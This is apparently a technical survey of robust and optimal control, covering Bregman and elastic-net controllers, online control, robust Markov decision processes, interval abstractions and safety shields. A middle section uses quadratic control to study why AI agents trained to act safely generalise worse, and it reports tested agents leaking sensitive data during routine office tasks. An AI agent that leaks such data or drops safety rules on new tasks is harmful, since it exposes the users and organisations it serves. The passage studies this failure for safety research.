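For q(x) = x², the divergence D(y, z) is (y − z)², the ordinary squared distance. In a system with one state variable, the next state is y + w, where y = ax + bu is the part the controller determines and w is the noise. Since y + w is the difference between y and −w, D(y, −w) is the cost of the next state when q is quadratic. Hassibi and colleagues keep D(y, −w) as the state cost for other choices of q. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the average of this cost is q(y) plus a constant, so the noise does not affect which control is best.

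They then require the value function to be mx² for some positive number m, leaving out the cost of the current state and constants. With a control penalty r, the condition is

min over u of r(u) + q(y) + my² = mx² for every x

Given q and m, this equation determines r; given r and m, it determines q. For example, with a = b = 1 and q = x², m = 0.618 gives r = u², the familiar LQR cost, while m = 0.3 gives r = 0.39u². In the quadratic case, the designer can obtain any weight on u² by choosing m, but in general the equation determines the shape of the remaining penalty, and the designer has to check that it is convex and positive.

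The best next state y satisfies q′(y) + 2my = 2mx/a, and the control u = (y − ax)/b brings the system there. This feedback is linear if q is quadratic and usually nonlinear otherwise.

Hassibi and colleagues' main example is the elastic-net penalty q(x) = |x| + εx², borrowed from statistics, where it pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. Here, the controller likewise brings the state to zero in one step if |x| is at most a/(2m). Otherwise, it moves the state to a distance of (2m|x|/a − 1)/(2(ε + m)) from zero. They use a = 1.2, b = 1 and ε = 0.01 with two values of m. The table applies their formulas to a noise-free run starting at x = 20 and adds an LQR with cost x² + u² for comparison.

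| Controller | Next states from x = 20 | One-step cancellation within | Penalty on small controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 8.13, 3.30, 1.34, … | never | u² |
| Elastic net, m = 0.07 | 8.33, 0 | 8.6 of the target | 0.049u² |
| Elastic net, m = 0.01 | 0 | 60 of the target | 0.007u² |

They conclude that the elastic-net controller drives the state to zero faster than a standard LQR. Part of that speed comes from the very small derived control penalty, shown in the last column. An LQR with cost x² + 0.007u² would also remove more than 99% of the error in one step. However, no LQR with a positive control penalty can drive the state here to exactly zero in finite time.

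The published condition on m needs a correction. As printed, it allows only values below about 0.051 in this example, which excludes m = 0.07. An inequality in the paper's proof gives a weaker condition that both values satisfy, and the control penalty derived in the paper is convex in both cases.

The cost that the controller minimises is a divergence, which can differ from the penalty q. If the controller aims for −0.5 and the noise adds 1, the state ends up at 0.5, where the elastic-net penalty is 0.5025 but the divergence is only 0.0025. The two agree for every noise value when q is quadratic, and for other penalties when there is no noise.

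Choosing the control penalty first gives other kinds of behaviour. With r(u) = e^|u| − |u| − 1, which penalises large controls heavily, the control grows only logarithmically with the error. For a = 0.99, b = 1 and m = 0.3, the control is 0.47 at distance 1 and 1.95 at distance 10. A penalty that becomes infinite beyond a limit keeps the control within that limit.

Hajar and colleagues extend the method to H-infinity control. The guarantee bounds the total of q(x) + r(u) by σ² times the total of s(w), where s is a convex penalty on the disturbance. The designer can choose two of these three functions freely. A non-quadratic s lets the designer use information about the disturbance, such as its sparsity.

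One example is a "safety controller" whose state penalty is x² within 0.2 of the target and infinite outside. In simulation, it kept the state inside this interval under three kinds of random noise. It used larger controls than the classical H-infinity controller, and it observed each disturbance before acting. A controller that had to act first could not keep the state inside if a single disturbance exceeded 0.4, the full width of the interval.

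### The target remains

Both versions assume that the penalties are convex, zero at the origin, and even, meaning that x and −x have the same penalty. The safe interval in the last example therefore has to be centred on the target. Without noise, q(x) + mx² falls by exactly q(x) + r(u) at every step, which Hassibi and colleagues use to prove stability. The Bregman controller always approaches its target, but it can do so in many ways, including some that are impossible for an LQR.

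It also does not help with the obstacle at (−2.5, 0). The penalties are even, so reversing the state reverses the control, and the control is zero when the state is zero. If a separate Bregman controller handles each coordinate, a vehicle that starts at (−5, 0) gets no sideways push and drives straight through the obstacle. The published result for a freely chosen state penalty also requires at least as many controls as state variables, but the vehicle in the running example has four state variables and two controls.

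Dropping the evenness assumption would not fix this. With linear dynamics, averaging the controls of a plan that passes the obstacle on the left and one that passes on the right also averages their paths. For any convex costs, the averaged plan costs no more than the average of the two plans' costs. The value function is therefore convex too, so it can't have the ridge behind the obstacle that a choice between two sides requires.

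A convex cost can still steer a vehicle around one side of an obstacle. For example, a penalty on positions with p_y below 0.6 is convex, and if it applies while the vehicle passes the obstacle, it pushes the vehicle over the top. The designer has to choose that side before writing the penalty, just as they have to choose the reference path in tracking.

### Convex costs that change at every step

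Online control allows such changing penalties. Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, considers a known linear system in which an adversary may choose both a bounded disturbance and a new convex cost at every step. The controller sees the cost function only after it has acted. Regret now means the extra cost compared with the best policy in some comparison class, where each policy faces the same costs and disturbances. Xu's bounds for convex costs cover three classes, for costs that are also Lipschitz:

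| Comparison policies | Regret over N steps, convex costs | With strongly convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| k given policies, possibly nonlinear or with memory | √(N log k) | log k |
| All linear responses to past disturbances within a fixed total size of a baseline | √(N log N) | no better than √(N log N) |
| Stable linear feedback u = −Kx | √(d_x N)/ρ | d_x d_u log N |

The table gives orders of growth, without constants. The numbers of state and control variables are d_x and d_u, and ρ measures how quickly the effect of a disturbance dies out. The result in the first row also requires the policies' trajectories to stay within a bounded distance of one another. Strongly convex costs curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as a positive definite quadratic does. A quadratic cost is not Lipschitz over an unbounded space, but the method can handle it if its slope is bounded over the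 region the system visits.

The method simulates where each comparison policy would have taken the system and uses these trajectories to build a reference path. A corrective control then steers the real system onto that path. For xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + uₙ + wₙ, a correction of −e removes a gap of e in one step. Correcting for each change of reference adds to the control cost, so the learning algorithm has to avoid large or frequent changes.

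Xu's framework does not require a stabilisable system. It covers, for example, a network whose controls can move load between nodes but can't change the total. No feedback can drive the network's state to zero, but the controller can still compete with policies that balance the load well. The framework goes beyond regulation to a point, although the cost is still convex.

These guarantees don't cover obstacle avoidance. The comparison class in the first row may include one policy that passes an obstacle on the left and another that passes it on the right. The algorithm for that row follows a weighted average of their trajectories, which may hit the obstacle. With convex costs, the average path can have a high cost only if at least one of the two policies does, but a collision penalty isn't convex. Following one policy at a time would avoid the averaging, but moving from the left route to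 the right could still take the system through the obstacle. A penalty that jumps at the obstacle's edge is also not Lipschitz.

Low regret also guarantees performance only relative to the comparison class, so if every policy in that class performs badly on some sequence of disturbances, the controller may perform just as badly. Xu contrasts this with robust control, which plans for the worst total cost. Xu also notes that unknown or nonlinear dynamics, partial observation and hard constraints would each require a new argument.

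## Quadratic control as a model of safe behaviour in AI agents

Each controller so far has had one task, but AI agents often have to do tasks they weren't trained on. Agents that behave safely on their training tasks often behave unsafely on new ones, even when they can still complete them. Slutzky and colleagues use linear-quadratic control to investigate why. They argue that training methods are only partly to blame, because the relationship between a task and a safe way of doing it can be more complex than the relationship between a task and a way of doing it without regard to safety. Their proof uses a quadratic cost, so it applies to safety only to the extent that such a cost can express it.

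In their set-up, a student learns by imitating a teacher on a set of training tasks. One teacher takes safety into account and another ignores it. The student then gets new tasks, and the researchers measure how far its actions differ from its teacher's. They compare actions instead of rewards because safety requirements can change how much reward is attainable.

### Risk avoidance and risk handling

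Risk avoidance means never entering a set of banned states that the agent knows in advance, such as a restricted area. Risk handling means limiting the loss of reward when disturbances, such as gusts of wind or phishing emails sent to an office agent, change how the system behaves. The vehicle in the running example needs both because it has to stay out of the obstacle and cope with the gusts.

H-infinity control models risk handling because it guards against the worst disturbance. It doesn't ban any states, and a quadratic cost can't do so either, because adding a repulsion term only moves the target. Slutzky and colleagues state that their theorem covers risk handling but not risk avoidance.

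### The theorem

A task here is the matrix Q in the quadratic cost, with its size limited to 1. The dynamics and R stay the same for all tasks. For each Q there are two controllers. The unsafe one is the LQR, and the safe one is the H-infinity controller with the smallest achievable σ². Each design rule is therefore a map from Q to a gain matrix K, and its Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in K per unit of change in Q. The theorem compares the two constants:

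L_safe ≥ c × L_unsafe, where c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

The bars denote the most that a matrix can stretch any vector, so a small ‖A‖ means that errors die out quickly without control. The theorem has three conditions:

- ‖A‖ is less than 1/(1 + √2(1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)), which is never more than 0.414.
- A, B, R and the disturbance matrix D are symmetric and commute, so a change of coordinates splits the system into independent systems with one state variable each.
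- In one of these small systems, neither the state's effect on the next state nor the disturbance's effect is zero. This has to be a system that attains α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how nearly a single small system combines the slowest decay, the strongest control and the lowest control penalty.

A system with one state variable shows the difference between the maps. Suppose the state follows xₙ₊₁ = 0.2xₙ + uₙ + wₙ, with control uₙ = −Kxₙ and cost qx² + u², so that q specifies the task. A constant disturbance w eventually holds the state at w/(0.8 + K), and the ratio of cost to disturbance energy is then (q + K²)/(0.8 + K)², which is lowest at K = q/0.8. As q increases, the robust gain equals q/0.8 until it reaches 0.2, where the control exactly cancels the 0.2xₙ term, and it stays at 0.2 for larger q.

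| Task weight q | LQR gain | H-infinity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.20 |

The robust gain rises by 1.25 per unit of q at its steepest, and the LQR gain by 0.21, so the true ratio is 6. The LQR needs little control, because 80% of any error disappears by itself in one step. In the robust problem, a push renews the error at every step, so the gain rises much more for a small increase in q.

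The theorem guarantees a factor of only 0.83 for this system, which would allow the robust map to be the flatter one. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that c can be below 1. They also say it can be arbitrarily large, but c is always less than 1/(2‖A‖), so this happens only as ‖A‖ approaches zero. In the one-variable system with 0.2 replaced by a smaller number a, the true ratio is (1 + a)/a, which also grows without limit, but the robust gain never exceeds a. The theorem's largest factors therefore come from systems that barely need a controller. At a = 0.01, for example, the true ratio is 101, but neither controller does much because the system settles almost at once without them.

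The theorem doesn't cover the running example, because a vehicle at rest keeps its position if nothing pushes it, which makes ‖A‖ at least 1. The safe teacher in the theorem is also an extreme case. As σ² increases, the H-infinity controller approaches the LQR, so a designer who accepts a weaker guarantee may get a less steep map, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

### From a steep map to a hard learning problem

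Suppose the student has learned the right gain for every training task and is given a new task at distance h from the nearest one. If it copies the gain for that nearest task, its error is at most L × h. A steeper map therefore needs more closely spaced training tasks for the same guarantee. The number of tasks needed rises quickly as the spacing shrinks, because a symmetric Q for ten state variables contains 55 separate numbers.

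That argument gives only an upper limit on the error, so the error can be small even when the limit is large. The map K = 1000Q has a very large Lipschitz constant, but a student that assumes a linear map can learn it everywhere from a few dozen examples. Doubling every gain doubles L without making the map any harder to learn. L also describes only the steepest part of the map, which may cover a small part of the task space. In the one-variable example, the robust map consists of two straight pieces, and the steep one covers 16% of the tasks. Slutzky and colleagues list as a limitation that the Lipschitz constant is a surrogate and that they rely on earlier literature to connect it to generalisation. The theorem is therefore a result about controllers, and the claim that safe behaviour is harder to learn across tasks depends on the experiments for support.

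### Linear systems

The first experiment estimates both Lipschitz constants from thousands of sampled tasks per system, in four and eight dimensions. The robust map consistently had the larger estimated constant, including in random systems that violated the theorem's conditions, with ‖A‖ as high as 0.7.

The researchers then trained neural networks on systems with ten state variables and ‖A‖ = 0.5, a case the theorem again does not cover. One network received Q and had to output K, with 64,000 training tasks and 16,000 test tasks. Another received Q and a state and had to output the control, with 800 training tasks and 200 test tasks. The errors are squared errors relative to the squared size of the correct answer, in ten-thousandths, so a value of 100 means the output was off by about 10%.

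| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, predicting K | safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| | unsafe | 13 | 14 |
| Linear, predicting u | safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | safe (avoidance) | 0.6 | 145 |
| | safe (handling) | 0.7 | 194 |
| | unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |

When predicting controls on new tasks, the student of the safe teacher is off by roughly 63%, compared with 6% for the student of the unsafe teacher. Both fitted their training tasks closely, so the gap comes from the change of task. This is much stronger evidence than the theorem, at least for these systems. However, the two students don't fit their training tasks equally well at every size. With 20 state variables, the network that predicts K had a training error of 188 for the safe teacher and 46 for the unsafe one, so the safe map was harder to fit even on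 the training tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest learning representations of the task that simplify its relationship to safe behaviour. The linear results fit this only loosely. With the safe teacher, the error was about a third as large in the experiment with 80 times as many training tasks, but that experiment also required a different output, so it is hard to tell how much the extra tasks helped.

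### A simulated quadcopter

The quadcopter experiment uses a simulated aircraft with 12 state variables. Each task sets a target position, and the aircraft has two seconds to fly there from a hover, with a cost based on squared distance. The avoidance variant adds 25 forbidden cubes with sides of 0.8, at fixed places below the height of the targets. In the handling variant, an adversary pushes the aircraft with a force of up to 20% of its weight.

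The teachers are neural networks that learned by trial and error in the simulator. The teacher for risk avoidance was trained to minimise the squared distance plus a penalty of up to 2,000 for each step inside a cube. With this penalty, the cost is no longer quadratic or even convex. The students trained on 30 targets and then had to fly to 10 others.

In the table, the error on new targets was about six times as large with the avoidance teacher as with the unsafe one, and about eight times as large with the handling teacher. So the gap extends to banned regions, but the theorem doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that, for two neighbouring targets behind an obstacle, the shorter route may pass it on the left for one and on the right for the other. The ideal controls then jump as the target moves, so the map from targets to controls has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the linear theory,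 the safe map is steeper than the unsafe one but has no such jumps.

The measured error is the difference between the student's rotor commands and the teacher's. We can't convert an error of 145 into a collision rate, because a small difference close to a cube could cause a collision, while a large one in open space might do no harm.

### A language model in office software

The last experiment uses customer-relationship software, where a company keeps records of its contacts and sales. The student is LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 2024 language model with about a billion parameters. The teacher is the much larger GPT-5.2. Its instructions contained the safety rules as well as the task in one version of the experiment, and only the task in the other. The tasks followed templates, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number. The student trained on 24 templates and was tested on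 six others.

The rules contain both kinds of safety. They ban the agent from saving personal information without first notifying the user, and they require it to warn the user about bad input, such as a phone number that doesn't have exactly ten digits or a task due before its start date. Slutzky and colleagues wrote these rules themselves because many of the benchmark's original rules only prescribed an arbitrary order for filling in fields.

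On held-out examples of the training templates, the student trained on the safe teacher differed from its teacher in 16.5% of actions, and the student trained on the unsafe teacher differed in 15.8%. On new templates, the safe student's rate rose by more than nine percentage points to 25.9%, while the unsafe student's rose only slightly, to 16.9%.

Part of that loss may have little to do with safety. An action counts as correct only if its text matches the teacher's exactly, but warnings to the user are free text, so a student that gives the right warning in different words is marked wrong. The safe teacher's demonstrations contain 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349. If the extra actions are mostly warnings, they make up about 12% of the safe total, and differences in wording on unfamiliar templates could then account for much of the gap. The study's rule checker, which passes or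 fails each run, would be a better test of the students than exact text matching.

The student also never saw the safety rules and had to infer them from the demonstrations, whereas an office agent can have its rules in its instructions at all times. The experiment therefore tests whether safe habits carry over, and it is weaker evidence of how well an agent follows rules it can read.

All three experiments in the 2026 study use imitation, which the study lists as a limitation. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes another approach, MOSAIC, which makes refusal an explicit action and trains the agent on comparisons between pairs of whole runs. On benchmarks unlike its training data, MOSAIC reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% and kept or improved performance on harmless tasks. Safety training can therefore help on new tasks, which is consistent with the 2026 study's claim that safety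 carries over less well than ability.

### When a failure is a single event

Under a quadratic cost, a hundred errors of 0.1 add up to the same total as one error of 1. This is reasonable for an aircraft that drifts around its target. But if an AI agent leaks a password whenever an error exceeds 0.5, only the single large error does any harm. The H-infinity guarantee has a similar problem. Halving a disturbance cuts the guaranteed limit on damage to a quarter, but a phishing email has no natural size.

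The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested agents for failures of this kind, looking for leaks of sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. According to TinyFish's *agents that complete the task can still leak*, a secondary account of the test, the best model met on average 84% of the safety criteria and about 85% of the correctness criteria, but only 40% of its runs were fully correct and fully safe. An agent can have a high average even if few of its runs meet every criterion. If a run had five independent criteria and the agent met each of them 84% of the time, it would meet all five in only 42% of runs.

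In the quadratic model, the safe controller can depend more sharply on the task than the unsafe one, even when the system is very simple and the teaching is perfect on every training task. Good safety scores on training tasks are therefore weak evidence that agents like these will be safe on new tasks. We can't use the model to estimate how often an agent will leak data, because its cost treats a leak as a somewhat larger error. To represent a leak as a separate event, the reward needs a jump like the one at the obstacle's edge in the running example.

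## Robust dynamic programming on finite and continuous states

A jump in the reward causes no difficulty when the system has finitely many states, because the designer can list the reward of each state. Robust dynamic programming then computes the worst-case value of every state. The model is usually a robust Markov decision process, in which a control leads to one of several next states, each with some probability, and the ambiguity set is a set of possible distributions over the next state.

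### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), solve such models by working backwards, much as in the derivation of the LQR. Let V(x) be the highest expected discounted reward that the controller can guarantee from state x. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

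V(x) = R(x) + γ × max over u of min over p in P(x, u) of Σ p(x′)V(x′)

P(x, u) is the set of probability distributions p over the next state x′ that seem possible when the controller applies u in state x.

Suppose a vehicle can squeeze past an obstacle or take a detour. If it squeezes past, it reaches the goal in one step with probability p, which lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise crashes. The detour is safe but passes through three more states. The reward is 1 at the goal, 0 after a crash and 0.2 in every other state, and the vehicle stays forever at the goal or the crash site. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 10 and a crash is worth 0. Working back from the goal, we find that the three detour states are worth 9.20, 8.48 and 7.83, so taking the detour from the start is worth 7.25. Squeezing past is worth 0.2 + 9p, or 6.5 in the worst case, so the robust controller takes the detour.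 For a nominal controller, which uses p = 0.8, squeezing past is worth 7.4, so it squeezes past.

For larger models, value iteration starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. To see why this works, suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most 1 in every state. For any fixed control and probabilities, their averages over the next state also differ by at most 1. Taking the minimum and then the maximum can't widen the gap, because if every number in a set changes by at most 1, so do its smallest and largest members. The reward R(x) is the same for both guesses and cancels, and the discount factor reduces the gap to at most 0.9. If T stands for the right-hand side and the bars for the largest difference in any state, then

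‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖

Such a T is called a contraction. The equation V = TV has exactly one solution, because T would bring two different solutions closer together, but applying T to a solution leaves it unchanged. With rewards between 0 and 1, every true value lies between 0 and 10, so a first guess of 0 is off by at most 10. Applying T 66 times brings the error below 0.01.

The argument uses the bounds on the reward only to keep the values finite, and it doesn't depend on the reward's shape. A finite set of states needs no notion of distance, so a jump in reward from 0 to 1 between two states causes no difficulty. This confirms the favourable part of what Leurent and colleagues say about robust dynamic programming. The controller here also sees each new state before it acts, whereas the robust value in the running example is computed for a sequence of controls fixed in advance.

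### Rectangularity and its price

The Bellman equation takes the worst probabilities separately at each state. Rectangularity is the assumption that the ambiguity set allows these probabilities to be chosen independently. Without it, the equation still has a solution, but the solution may be lower than the true worst case.

Suppose a task has two steps, which succeed with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, and θ is either 0.2 or 0.8. If θ is a fixed property of the system, both steps succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for either value. Dynamic programming starts with the second step, where the worst case is θ = 0.8 and the chance of success is 0.2. At the first step the worst case is θ = 0.2, so the computed probability of completing the task is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which no single θ can produce. A controller that used this value would wrongly prefer a safe alternative with a success probability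 of 0.1.

The friction coefficients in the running example raise the same problem. Under a steady push in both directions, a vehicle with fixed coefficients settles on one heading between about 27 and 63 degrees. A rectangular set also includes vehicles that swerve from one heading in this range to another halfway through the run. A planner that uses this set therefore needs more room around the obstacle than is physically necessary.

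The designer can choose how freely the worst-case model may vary within each state. In a small model used in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one control reaches a good state with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ. Let θ again be 0.2 or 0.8. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst-case θ may differ between controls, so each control has a guaranteed success probability of only 0.2. Under s-rectangularity, the same θ applies to both controls in that state, so choosing between them with a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.5. Randomising can therefore help under s-rectangularity, but it isn't needed under (s,a)-rectangularity, where some optimal policy always picks the same control in the same state, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

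Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) restates the result for uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst case to within ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ε).

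The proof uses a model with only one control, so the controller has no decisions to make. The unknowns are n numbers between 0 and 1 that appear in the transition probabilities and must satisfy many linear constraints. Very large rewards push the worst-case values towards 0 or 1, and finding 0–1 values that meet all the constraints is a standard hard problem. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this construction needs many constraints, whereas the sets they study have a single limit on the total error.

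The two-step example is not hard in this sense, because we can evaluate a policy once for each of the two values of θ and take the lower result. With 30 such unknowns, we would have to check about a billion combinations. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, suggest a compromise in which all transition probabilities are mixtures of r common factors, and the worst case is chosen separately for each factor. To evaluate a policy, they use value iteration on a second decision problem with only r states.

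A designer can always enlarge the ambiguity set until it is rectangular. The minimum over a larger set is never higher, so the guarantee remains valid, just as 0.04 is a valid lower bound on a true worst case of 0.16. Rectangularity may also be unavoidable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that whenever the Bellman equation gives the correct worst case for every policy, an s-rectangular set with the same values exists.

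### What a grid costs

The obvious way to apply all this to a vehicle is to divide its state space into cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables:

| State variables | Cells, at 50 per axis | Memory for one number per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 20 kilobytes |
| 4 (running example) | 6.25 million | 50 megabytes |
| 6 (a drone's position and velocity) | 15.6 billion | 125 gigabytes |
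| 12 (the simulated quadcopter) | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion terabytes |

Value iteration on the running example is feasible on an ordinary computer if each cell leads to only a few others. With four possible controls, each round updates 25 million pairs of cell and control, so 66 rounds make about 1.65 billion updates. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the work by at least 16, however, and the quadcopter requires too much computation at any useful resolution.

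A grid also introduces errors. Suppose the cells are 0.2 wide and the model moves the vehicle to the centre of its cell after every step. If the vehicle moves less than 0.1 per step, it never leaves its cell in the model, so the model predicts that it stays still while the real vehicle drifts into the obstacle. The worst-case value computed from such a model is therefore not a guarantee for the real system.

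### Interval models of a continuous system

Interval abstraction makes the grid error part of the ambiguity set, which *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes as building the discretisation error directly into the abstraction. For each cell and control, the designer finds lower and upper bounds, valid for every starting point in the cell, on the probability of landing in each of the other cells. These bounds define a finite model with interval transition probabilities.

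Suppose a vehicle's position follows xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + 1 + wₙ, where wₙ is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the cells are [0, 1), [1, 2) and so on. From the centre of the first cell, at 0.5, the vehicle always lands in the second. From either edge it lands there half the time; otherwise it stays in the first cell if it started at the left edge, or reaches the third if it started at the right. The probability of moving from the first cell to the second therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, and the probabilities of staying in the first and of reaching the third each lie between 0 and 0.5.

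The worst case within such intervals is easy to compute. The algorithm gives each next cell its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the cells with the lowest values, up to their upper bounds. If the second cell is worth 8 and the third contains an obstacle and is worth 0, the worst case is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. The true probabilities always lie inside the intervals, so a policy computed for the cells does at least as well on the continuous system as in the worst case of the finite model.

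Jumps in the reward don't matter here either. The designer can give each cell the lowest reward inside it, so a cell that touches the obstacle gets 0. This underestimates the reward near the edge, but the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee is conservative because it allows the vehicle to be at the worst point in its cell at every step. In the example, the intervals give a lower bound of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the probability of advancing exactly one cell twice in a row. The true probability is 0.375 from the worst starting points and 0.75 from the centre. Smaller cells give tighter intervals. For starting points between 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of reaching the second cell is between 0.9 and 1.

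*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds interval models when the dynamics and the noise distribution are both unknown, using observed transitions that each consist of a state, a control and the next state. The method must account for sampling error and for variation within each cell. To bound the variation, it needs known Lipschitz constants, which limit how far apart two nearby starting points can end up. These constants can be overestimates, but larger constants widen the intervals. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that bounds based on Lipschitz constants can include transitions that never occur in the data.

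Nazeri and colleagues save memory by bounding each coordinate of the next state separately. On the running example's grid, a full table could need bounds for 6.25 million destination cells for every cell and control, while bounds for the four coordinates need only 4 × 50 = 200 entries. They tested the method on five systems, including a four-dimensional planar robot with friction. Compared with a recent method that uses the full table, it raised the guaranteed probability of completing the task by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory.

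The saving requires the noise in each coordinate to be independent of the noise in the others. A gust that lasts for a whole step changes both the position and the velocity of a vehicle, so the running example violates this condition unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects. Only the list of destinations becomes shorter, so the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

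The guarantee concerns the probability of meeting a specification, such as reaching the goal without touching an obstacle. It holds with a chosen level of confidence, since the data could be unrepresentative. Robust dynamic programming can therefore be used on continuous state spaces as well as finite ones when the system has few state variables.

### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses finite models with interval probabilities to keep a learning agent safe. A shield is a program that restricts an agent's actions during and after training. The agent can pursue any reward within those restrictions. Earlier shields mostly assumed exact knowledge of the probabilities that matter for safety.

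The method first samples every action in every state and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. If 9 out of 10 samples lead to a given state, the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to almost 1, and with 900 out of 1,000 it runs from 0.88 to 0.92. The intervals in a full model must be wider, because all of them have to be correct at the same time.

A robust Bellman equation then gives an upper bound β(x) on the probability of a safety violation from state x, assuming the safest actions and the worst probabilities:

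β(x) = 1 in unsafe states, and otherwise β(x) = min over u of max over p in P(x, u) of Σ p(x′)β(x′)

This equation has no discount factor, so the contraction argument fails. A safe state that leads only to itself satisfies it with any β from 0 to 1, although the true probability is 0. The shield gets round this by requiring only that the right-hand side never exceed β. Any β with this property is a valid upper bound, but a loose one makes the shield stricter than necessary. (The safety Bellman equations in the later section on avoidance use the distance to failure instead of a probability.)

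The shield also tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. Suppose the budget is 0.10, and an action leads to state A with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to state B. If β is 0.02 in A and 0.20 in B, the worst-case risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074, so the shield allows the action. The agent can use the remainder to raise its budget in A to 0.057, which permits riskier choices there. An action that always leads to B has a risk of 0.20, so the agent can choose it only some of the time, and only if the average risk stays within the budget.

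Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. If β is exact, the best allowed policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy. In experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, their robust shields met the required safety level. A shield built from the single best estimate of each probability often failed to meet it with small and moderate amounts of data. The robust shields earned less reward when data were scarce, and sometimes the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. The safety rates come from only 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

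These intervals cover sampling error in a model that is already finite. The proof of safety extends to an infinite system if a finite model captures everything relevant to safety. A plain grid doesn't meet this condition for a vehicle, because the chance of a collision depends on where in a cell the vehicle is. A designer would need intervals that hold for every point in the cell, as in the method of Nazeri and colleagues.

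### Why approximating the value function can fail

Systems with many state variables need a more compact representation than a table of cells, commonly a weighted sum of a few fixed functions of the state, called features, that approximates the value. Each round computes target values from the Bellman equation and then fits the weights to them by least squares. The Bellman step reduces the largest error in any state, but the fit minimises an average squared error and can make the largest error bigger.

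This example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. A single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the approximate values are c and 2c for some weight c. In the nominal model, each state leads to either state with probability 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 1.5c in both states. The least-squares fit gives a new weight of 0.81c, so repeated updates shrink the weight towards its correct value of 0.

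Now suppose the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the two next states. If sampling error makes c slightly negative, the second state has the lower estimated value, so the worst case is always a move to that state. The target becomes 0.9 × 2c, and the fit gives 1.08c, so the error grows by 8% per round. Starting from c = −0.1, the weight reaches about −220 after 100 rounds. With a table of exact values, the error would have shrunk by 10% per round.

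Li and colleagues explain that earlier work avoided this by restricting the ambiguity set. In 2014, Tamar, Mannor and Xu required each next state's probability under every model in the set to be less than 1/γ times its probability under a nominal model. For γ = 0.9, the increase must stay below about 11%, whereas the example above doubles a probability. Later work used weaker conditions, but the sets still had to shrink in proportion to 1 − γ. Directly minimising the error in the Bellman equation doesn't solve the problem either, because the minimum inside the equation makes the optimisation non-convex.

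### A game against K simulators

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the form of the ambiguity set. The designer supplies K simulators that can each generate a next state from any state and control, and the algorithm doesn't need their equations. At each state, the worst case is taken over weights w₁, …, w_K in an allowed set, and the next state follows the mixture Σ wₖPₖ, where Pₖ is the distribution produced by simulator k. The set is s-rectangular because the weights can be chosen separately at each state but must be the same for all controls there.

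This is a game between the controller and an opponent that game theorists call nature. The controller picks a control at random according to its policy, while nature picks a simulator according to its weights, and neither sees the other's choice. For the running example, the designer could supply four simulators, one for each combination of friction coefficients of 0.5 and 1. Nature can switch at every step, so these four also roughly cover the values in between if the steps are short. Using 0.5 for half the steps and 1 for the other half slows the vehicle about as much as a constant 0.75. (The intersection example in a later section also uses a finite set of models.)

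To evaluate a fixed policy, the algorithm alternates between two tasks:

1. Holding nature's weights fixed, it estimates Q(x, u, k), the total discounted reward if the controller uses u and nature uses simulator k now, and both follow their current policies afterwards. It learns this from simulated steps by comparing each prediction with the reward received plus γ times the next prediction.
2. It averages Q over the controller's choices and adds the result for each simulator to a running total Sₖ. If nature may use any weights, its new weight on simulator k is proportional to exp(−Sₖ/λ), so simulators that have been bad for the controller become more likely. The constant λ controls how sharply nature favours them.

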